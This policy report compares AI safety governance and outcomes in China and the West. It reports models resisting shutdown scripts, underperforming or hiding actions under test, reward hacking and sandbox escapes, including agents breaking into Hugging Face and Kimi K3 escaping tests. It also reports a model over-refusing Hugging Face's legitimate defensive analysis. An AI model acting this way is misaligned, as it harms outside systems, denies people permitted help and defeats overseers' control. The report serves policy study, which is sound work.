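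One of his laboratory's projects shows how research could travel this way. AgentDoG is a monitor for AI agents that flags unsafe behaviour and explains where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. The laboratory published it with a test of 500 agent interactions that people had checked. WG9's six priorities for 2026 include agent safety and guardrails, so Zhou could propose a standard that calls for such a monitor. (Nothing suggests that he has.)

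Other institutions would then help draft the standard, the committee would ask for comments, and the government would publish it, most likely as a recommendation. Companies would have to comply only if officials later made it mandatory or began using it to judge registrations. The process is long, but one standard would reach every company, whereas researchers who publish a paper have to persuade the engineers at each one.

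Zhou can't decide this alone. WG9's vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that tests the security of information technology. The group's other priorities reflect these organizations' concerns: grading applications by risk, assessing companies' security, supervising human-like chat services and protecting data. None of the six priorities is specifically about biological weapons or deceptive models.

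Companies also help write the standards. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group, alongside state institutes and banks, helped draft TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to using AI safely. Company engineers know what is practical, but companies can also weaken a requirement before it applies to them. Concordia AI joined WG9 in 2026, so at least one member specialises in severe risks.

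Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* casts doubt on whether academic debate has much influence on Chinese policy. It argues that the Cyberspace Administration became cautious about new binding law after the generative AI rules and has kept its influence through TC260's yearly framework. If so, a researcher who sits on TC260 has a better chance of changing what companies do than one who only publishes.

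### Loss of control, from papers to Framework 3.0

TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. *Responding to AI Risks* (China Media Project, 2024) noted that the framework included the possibility of AI becoming autonomous and trying to take control from humans. Three months after the framework was published, Fudan University researchers reported that two open models could copy themselves without human help. Their paper drew wide attention, but it came too late to be the source of the idea in the framework.

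Individual experts probably mattered more than any single research result. A few Chinese scientists had worried about AI safety since the late 2010s, and *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how well-connected experts gradually brought the subject into policy. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition of loss of control in AI. It distinguished a system ceasing to work as its rules or operators intend from people losing the ability to manage it.

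Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, made preventing loss of control a principle and added the scenario of a sudden leap in intelligence. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read the new version as evidence of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, explained the change on the regulator's website. According to China Daily, he called it a "major leap" from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. His article is evidence that officials trusted the laboratory to interpret the principle, though not that the laboratory wrote it.

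TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* came out on 14 September 2026. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, its drafters included 26 research institutes, universities and companies. The framework no longer treats loss of control as only a future scenario. The committee describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and others that deliberately did worse or hid what they had done when they noticed they were being tested. It also describes models that broke out of isolated test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores.

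That last case closely resembles what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face two months earlier. TC260 attributes the cases to industry reports and does not cite particular Chinese papers, so American incidents may have influenced this part of the framework at least as much as Chinese research did.

Wen Yuheng, a law professor quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says the framework isn't mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. The framework's appendix on agents recommends giving each agent a unique identity and as few permissions as possible, requiring human approval for risky actions, and withdrawing an agent's credentials when it is taken out of use.

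An official Chinese policy on AI agents from May 2026 asks developers to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour, and to leave final decisions to users. Outlook India describes these as requirements, while People's Daily Online calls the document guidelines. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, officials plan mandatory standards, registration and product recalls for high-risk fields such as healthcare, and self-regulation for low-risk ones, which helps explain the difference. The policy also aims for 70 percent of major industries to adopt agents by 2027.

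The first firm obligation on AI agents may come from a mandatory national standard, which the Chinese government approved for drafting in July 2026. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026) reports that the standard will give regulators a legal basis for testing agents and controlling access to the market. China Mobile and two state technical institutes are leading the drafting.

The planned standard covers products and services for the public, but the break-outs TC260 describes happened during testing, when the agents had no customers. The standard could therefore miss the cases that most worried TC260. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, had singled out the same danger two weeks before Framework 3.0 appeared.

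Of the existing requirements, ethics rules issued in April 2026 apply most directly to work inside laboratories. *AI Safety in China* explains that companies, universities and institutes must set up committees to review AI projects before they go ahead, and that some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. These reviews could catch a dangerous experiment early, but a company's own committee may do the first one, and officials haven't yet settled many details.

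Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has helped shape Chinese AI rules, says those rules don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. According to ChinAI's summary of an interview with her, the system relies mostly on researchers to behave ethically and report promptly to officials. A Chinese company whose model resists shutdown in a laboratory test therefore appears to have no specific legal duty to fix the fault before publishing the weights.

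### Promises, certificates and CnAISDA

Voluntary commitments could fill some of this gap. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model they couldn't keep below it. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) records that Zhipu signed. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had done what they promised, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

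The commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 closely resemble the Seoul commitments. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) issued an expanded version in July 2025 with more on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, didn't sign the second but kept selling its models. CAICT promised to follow up with disclosure and testing, according to IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). Another 13 companies signed commitments on agents in February 2026. No regulator can fine a company for breaking any of these commitments.

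CAICT's published tests from 2025 concentrated on invented facts and coding models. In February 2026 it broadened its safety benchmark to include deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, but the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new subjects.

Companies that take part in CAICT's tests get certificates. In its 2025 test of 15 coding models, CAICT rated two as high risk and nine as medium, but it seldom names the models, so buyers often can't use the results to avoid the risky ones. A certificate may help a company advertise a safe model, but companies with dangerous models can choose not to take part.

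CnAISDA is a coalition of eight institutions that advises the government and represents China abroad. It has no power to make companies take part, and in 2025 it set no binding requirements. Singer and colleagues expect its influence to come mainly from the higher standing it gives its members, and they take a speech by Xi Jinping as a sign that its experts may already be influencing the leadership. Zhou is one of those experts, and if CnAISDA makes officials listen to him more closely, its main effect on Chinese companies could come through TC260.

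### The unfinished Chinese AI law

Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have proposed a national AI law, which could create duties for developers directly. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences group wants developers to monitor and assess extreme risks and guard against catastrophes caused by loss of control. A group centered on the China University of Political Science and Law has called for safety standards and emergency procedures for frontier AI. The third group, at Nanjing University, published a 13-page draft in April 2026 that leaves most details to later rules.

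These are scholars' proposals and have no official status. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued against a unified law, one because conditions were "not ripe" and the other because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. The government has instead added to existing law. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and supervision of AI risks but doesn't specify which tests developers should run.

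### Company safety plans in Western law

In the West, written safety plans began as company documents. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own plans. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the third version of Google DeepMind's plan on 22 September 2025. A week later, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such a plan and follow it.

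| Law | Dates | Main duties on severe risks | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Developers that sign the Code also write a safety framework and report on each model to regulators | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Regulators can also order a model's withdrawal |
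| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The United States has no single federal rule on AI safety, so it relies on state laws and companies' own policies. Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315.

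SB 53 and the EU Code explicitly cover loss of control, as do some companies' own policies, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). Under SB 53, a Californian developer must report a model that deceives it to get round the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. China's planned agent standard, as announced, would cover neither case unless the model was part of a public product.

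The companies' documents are clearly the model for the plans these laws require, but outside experts also had influence. California's governor commissioned a report on frontier AI from experts led by academics at Stanford and Berkeley and the head of the Carnegie Endowment, and SB 53 drew on it. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the EU Code. University researchers have therefore had a direct route into Western law, much as Zhou has into Chinese standards.

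The drawback of copying the companies' approach is that developers still set most of their own limits. Under SB 53, California can punish a company for breaking its current plan, but the company may weaken that plan as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, seven weeks after SB 53 took effect.

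### Speed, reach and force

Chinese regulators can move quickly on a subject they consider urgent. They published draft rules for AI companions in December 2025, and binding rules took effect seven months later. Rules on severe risks have taken much longer in both China and the West. TC260 included loss of control in its framework in September 2024, and the government took another 22 months to approve even the plan for a mandatory standard on agents. In the West, about 27 months passed between Anthropic's first policy and SB 53 taking effect.

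These rules cover different developers and models because they have different triggers. Chinese registration covers even small companies if they offer a public service, but it doesn't cover a frontier model until someone offers it as a public service. SB 53 applies to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's duties apply to the most capable models on the European market, including open-weight ones. A large Chinese model could therefore face stricter legal duties on catastrophic risk in Europe than at home, though these would be difficult to enforce against copies that people have already downloaded.

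Chinese registration is the most forceful of these systems, since a company can't legally launch without it. A $1 million fine is trivial for OpenAI, although the bad publicity might matter. The European Commission can order a model's withdrawal, but it gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026.

One argument for the Chinese approach is that state duties are firmer than voluntary promises, such as the one Anthropic abandoned. Outlook India contrasts Anthropic's proposal for independent monitors inside companies with China's reliance on legal obligations, state standards and outside testing. When journalists asked about American researchers' warnings, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "no single country or enterprise" could solve the problem alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To* (2026). He was mainly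 arguing for international cooperation, but his remark also fits the case against leaving safety to companies.

The argument is sound for content, where China has a working system of tests and approvals. For loss of control, the comparison is between Western promises and Chinese duties that mostly don't exist yet. Regulators still lack some of the tests they would need. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the Cyberspace Administration, says that China urgently needs regular professional tests of models' guardrails, and tests for contaminated training data and for hidden backdoors in open-source components.

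Governments can also weaken requirements before they take effect. The draft rules on AI companions required companies to have a person take over the conversation when a user appeared suicidal. The final version requires them only to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact, which is much easier to do at scale. Companies that make agents may well ask for similar changes to the mandatory standard.

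## Comparing the results: disclosure, safeguards and incidents

Chinese developers publish fewer safety results than the leading American ones, and their models have complied with harmful requests more often in American government tests. But the most serious known incidents of 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, which do a lot of safety research in-house. It is hard to tell how much these differences come from who does the research, because the companies also differ in capability, money and the laws they operate under.

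### Published results for 857 Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 models, or 3.6 percent. Only nine models, or 1.1 percent, had published results by launch day.

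A result counted only if it concerned a named model and a subject such as harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It could be a figure or a substantive conclusion, according to Arab48, an Arabic-language news site. A general statement about testing didn't count. For example, DeepSeek says in a public document that it evaluates its models for safety and attacks them to find weaknesses, but readers can't tell from this how any particular release performed.

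SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. That leaves 13 with some disclosure but no qualifying result, presumably because the disclosure was too general. The firm searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports, and it stressed that a company could have run tests without publishing them.

The percentage depends heavily on what counts as a release. The total includes 741 product models and 116 research models, with different sizes and versions of the same model counted separately. If a company released a model in eight sizes and published tests of only the largest, it would have results for 12.5 percent of its releases under SemiAnalysis's rule, but 100 percent if the whole family counted as one release.

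Grouping the models into families could change the overall figure a lot. Assuming an average of five releases per family, the 857 releases would form about 171 families. The share of families with at least one published result would be 18 percent if the 31 results all came from different families, and about 6 percent if they came from only ten. In both cases, most families would still have no published result.

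The strict rule is reasonable because safety training can work differently on models of different sizes. The RealSafe-R1 training, for example, left a 7-billion-parameter model far more overcautious than a 32-billion-parameter one. But the rule lowers the percentage for any company that releases many sizes. Version names also differ between companies, and SemiAnalysis warned against using its percentages to rank them.

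SemiAnalysis gave no American figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, but they also release small and specialised models, so they would probably score well below 100 percent under the same rule. A fairer comparison would apply the rule only to both countries' main models and start later than 2021, because hardly any developer published such tests that year.

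The firm also found that, by the time of its review, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. This finding depends less on how one counts. Two months after the review, Tencent's system card for Hy4 narrowed the gap.

Concordia AI had already made a simpler count of 13 leading Chinese companies in 2025, which ZDNet Korea summarises. Nine had published technical reports, and three had given specific safety results. None had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse, or on loss of control. The 23 percent of companies that gave specific safety results is much higher than SemiAnalysis's 3.6 percent because a company needs only one report with such results to qualify. The count also ended in June 2025, so it excludes DeepSeek's safety tests of R1, which *Nature*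 published three months later.

Both counts cover only published material, and Chinese companies give officials much more. ChinaTalk describes companies preparing safety assessment reports of over 100 pages and lists of at least 10,000 blocked terms to get a service approved. Much of this concerns content security, so it would not fill the gap in published tests for biological weapons. But a Chinese company with no public safety results may still have given officials extensive safety documents.

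### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares Chinese and Western companies directly. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas up to 3 June 2026, from company documents, news reports, test results and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The overall scores are averages on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F none.

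| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D− | D+ |
| Zhipu | 0.88 (D−) | F | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | F | C− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D− | D− |
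| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | D− |

The top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, lead the three Chinese companies by much less on current harms than on information sharing. Converting the letter grades back into numbers gives the top three an average of 2.9 for information sharing and the Chinese companies 0.9. For current harms, the averages are about 2.2 and 1.4. Zhipu and Alibaba also scored higher on current harms than Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

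This matters because the current-harms grade relies partly on tests of the models, which a company can't pass by writing a good policy document. But the experts also considered privacy, watermarks and military work, so the grade doesn't measure safeguards alone. The tests are largely in English, and a model may refuse a request in English that it would answer in Chinese, or the reverse.

The information-sharing grade is more clearly biased against Chinese companies. Its indicators include reporting to a process run by the G7, a group of rich democracies that doesn't include China, and signing the EU's code of practice. Another is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. Zhipu did, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral did not. The institute tried to reduce the bias by giving the experts an explanation of Chinese law for each area, and the panel included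 Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing.

The Future of Life Institute accepts that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice and has to assume official company reports are true. So a company that tested thoroughly but kept the results private would get a low grade for risk assessment. The institute's comments on Zhipu and Alibaba are less flattering than their grades for current harms suggest. It attributes the two companies' ratings for safety policy and governance mostly to Chinese regulation and finds little sign of independent leadership on safety.

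Mistral, which came last, objected that the method doesn't suit companies that release open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection has some basis, since one indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training. But users' ability to remove safeguards is a weakness of open models, and an index that ignored it would be less accurate.

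### Tests of the models themselves

Concordia AI does not have to rely on what companies disclose, because it runs its own tests of models from different countries and publishes the results on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. In early results, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in all these areas. Risk scores for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose sharply at first and later fell in some areas.

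More recent updates, which Wagner and Lindblad list in Concordia AI's newsletter, are less reassuring. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform less than a month before the August update, so changes in the tests may account for some of the rise. Risk can also rise because models have become more capable, even if their safeguards are no worse. A standard set of tests can't measure how a model would hold up against a patient attacker who kept changing approach. Concordia AI also has a commercial interest, since DeepSeek later paid it to test V4 Pro.

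CAISI has found the largest difference in safeguards between Chinese and American models. Just Security counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. In one comparison, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

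This is good evidence that the DeepSeek model refused far too little, but ordinary fraud is a different problem from biological weapons. CAISI's purpose was also wider than safety. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by its parent agency, NIST, compares cost and adoption and presents censorship as a risk to American security. CAISI has an obvious national interest in the result, though anyone with enough computing power can download the model and repeat the test.

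The Chinese models were also less capable. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 Pro was the best Chinese model CAISI had assessed by April 2026. According to Digital Today, results on nine tests put V4 Pro at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. V4 Pro scored about 200 points more than Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

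On the scale CAISI used in a later report, 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the same scale applies, 200 points means about 3.2 times the odds. For a task that Kimi K2.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro's chance would then be about 76 percent:

$$\frac{3.16}{1+3.16}\approx 0.76$$

In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One exercise used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious result an attacker can achieve. The most capable American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

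Another exercise simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. Real attacks are harder, because the simulated network had no defenders and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

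Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. But the institutes tested the American closed models with safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability, so the test can't show how much weaker Kimi's protections were. To find out, the institutes would have to repeat the exercises on the American models as customers use them.

### The Hugging Face attack and other incidents

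In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents in a sandbox meant to be cut off from the internet. Colville explains that the agents first got out through an internal tool for installing software that OpenAI had allowed to use the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, and METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

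OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main cause of the Hugging Face attack. Its researchers had known about the problem for ten years. In 2016 a team that included Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly, and could outscore human players without finishing the race. Despite this experience, OpenAI left its agents a way onto the internet.

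Anthropic's three breaches of outside organisations also happened during evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the incidents dated back to April and involved misconfigured tests, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. The same month, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

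The Hugging Face attack also showed that strict safeguards can hinder defence. Hugging Face asked an American closed model to help analyse data from the break-in, but the model's safeguards mistook the request for hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own computers, as Just Security recounts. A test that only counted refusals of hacking questions would have scored this mistake in the American model's favour.

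No Chinese company has disclosed anything comparable, although several have written about agents that cheat. A column in *The Korea Times*, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, notes that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, co-wrote a paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

Outside tests give good reason to doubt that Chinese models are easier to contain. In August Frontier Security, an American start-up, tested Kimi K3 in a sandbox that mistakenly allowed access to some websites, and the model immediately searched GitHub for answers. Kimi K3 also broke out of one of the British institute's test environments. These cases make the lack of reported incidents at Moonshot less reassuring, though they don't show what happened inside the company.

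Chinese rules make disclosure less likely. Since 2025, companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law doesn't guarantee public disclosure either. In the Hugging Face case, though, the public first heard about the break-in from the victim, before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers. Colville argues that developers and victims are both less likely to go public in China.

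### Why a company might report more incidents

The number of incidents that become public depends on how often a company runs agents, how often they escape, and how many of the escapes it notices and discloses:

$$\text{public incidents}=\text{runs}\times\text{escape rate}\times\text{share noticed}\times\text{share disclosed}$$

Suppose one company runs 100,000 tests and an agent escapes in one of every 20,000, making five escapes. It notices four and discloses them all. Another company runs 20,000 tests and has an escape in one of every 4,000, which also makes five. It notices two and discloses one. The second company's escape rate is five times as high, but the public sees only a quarter as many incidents. (All these figures are invented.)

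More capable models can raise both the number of runs and the escape rate. A company has more reason to run thousands of agents once they can do useful work, and a model that is better at hacking will find more ways out of a sandbox. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". That seems a poor reason to speed up, but he may well be right that American companies met the problem first because their AI was more advanced.

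Anthropic's count is clearly due in part to its openness, because the company reviewed many old tests and published what it found. A company that never looked would have nothing to report. OpenAI deserves less credit for revealing the Hugging Face attack, because the victim had already announced the break-in.

But weak practice played a part at both companies. An installation tool with internet access is an ordinary security hole, and Anthropic took until July to disclose breaches that had begun in April. Fixing these failures required no new science. A company with excellent alignment researchers can still configure a test badly, especially if its engineers set up tests faster than anyone can check them.

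Rates would be more useful than totals. Anthropic found its three breaches among more than 140,000 evaluations, or about one in 47,000. The British institute's rate was about 8 percent, several thousand times higher, but the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and counted many kinds of unauthorised action, not just successful break-ins. To compare companies, outsiders would need to know how many tests each one ran, what access the agents had and how carefully anyone searched the logs.

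### Capability, money, open weights and law

The gap in capability between Chinese and American models affects almost every comparison, because a developer whose model can give an attacker little help has less reason to build expensive filters or test for rare dangers. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, while CAISI estimates eight months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could grow to nine months.

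Money also matters, because testing can be expensive. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack, they allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so ten attempts at that one exercise could use a billion tokens. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. In Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026), officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu say their industry is short of resources, though one analyst suspected them of lobbying for permission to buy more American chips.

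Smaller Chinese developers are also under strong pressure to keep releasing models. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* explains that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu don't make a profit and need new models to raise money. A delay for safety testing could therefore hurt them more than it would hurt Alibaba or Tencent. Yet Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights and Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi's training, so commercial pressure doesn't rule out precautions. American companies face it too, as Anthropic showed when it weakened its promise to pause.

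CAISI tested DeepSeek's openly released models without the filter that DeepSeek uses on its own service. That filter had made a large difference in DeepSeek's tests of R1, so a test of the weights alone may underestimate how well the company protects its own customers. It gives a much better idea of what a criminal could do with a downloaded model.

Disclosure laws differ between countries, but they don't fully explain the differences between companies. SemiAnalysis noted that China's binding rules don't require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do, while California's SB 53 requires public reports. Yet Anthropic published a detailed system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before SB 53 existed. Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index despite being based in the EU, which has some of the strictest AI rules.

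### How much the division of research could explain

The AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison of differences between companies with differences between countries. Its five American and British developers average 1.78 points overall, about one point more than the three Chinese companies, which average 0.74. But Anthropic scored two points more than xAI, although both are American and can buy the best chips. That gap is larger than the average difference between the Western and Chinese companies, so nationality can't explain all the variation in scores.

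In-house research may be part of the explanation, because the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. But the comparison is partly circular. Publishing technical safety research is one of the index's indicators, so a company with many safety researchers scores higher even if none of their work reaches its models. Those researchers can also write the policies and answer the questionnaires that count towards other indicators. Nine companies are also too few to separate the effect of a safety team from that of good management or careful founders.

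Anthropic limited Mythos to a few trusted organisations in early April 2026 because of its hacking ability. About four months later, in August, Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for the same reason, but only for two weeks. The four-month lag is shorter than the capability gap, so Chinese companies may have started taking precautions against hacking simply because their models had become good enough at it to need them.

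Anthropic added classifiers against biological weapons to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory warned about biological and chemical risks two months later, but Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, released that September, had no separate category for such weapons. Tencent's Hy4 system card came out in November 2026, 18 months after Opus 4. A capability gap of six to nine months would account for a third to a half of that delay.

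Money and law could explain some of the remaining time, and Chinese companies may have done private work on biological risks. But a major state laboratory had published a warning, and no Chinese developer is known to have acted on it for more than a year afterwards. At Anthropic, the researchers who developed the classifiers worked for the company that had to deploy them. This contrast is the best evidence that the division of research matters, though it is only one case.

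The division probably explains a good part of the gap in published tests for biological weapons and loss of control, because someone inside a company has to run those tests before launch. It probably explains less of the gap in safeguards, because Chinese companies can already build filters and the regulator requires them to for prohibited content. We can infer very little from it about incidents. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that in-house testing can prevent some accidents, but nobody outside the companies can count how many it prevents.

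ByteDance's new safety department could help separate these causes. ByteDance faces the same Chinese rules and limits on American chips as Alibaba and Tencent, and it can also pay for research with income from its other businesses. If its next major models have better safeguards and more thorough testing than models of similar ability from those two companies, in-house research would be a likely reason. If not, capability, money and law would look more important.
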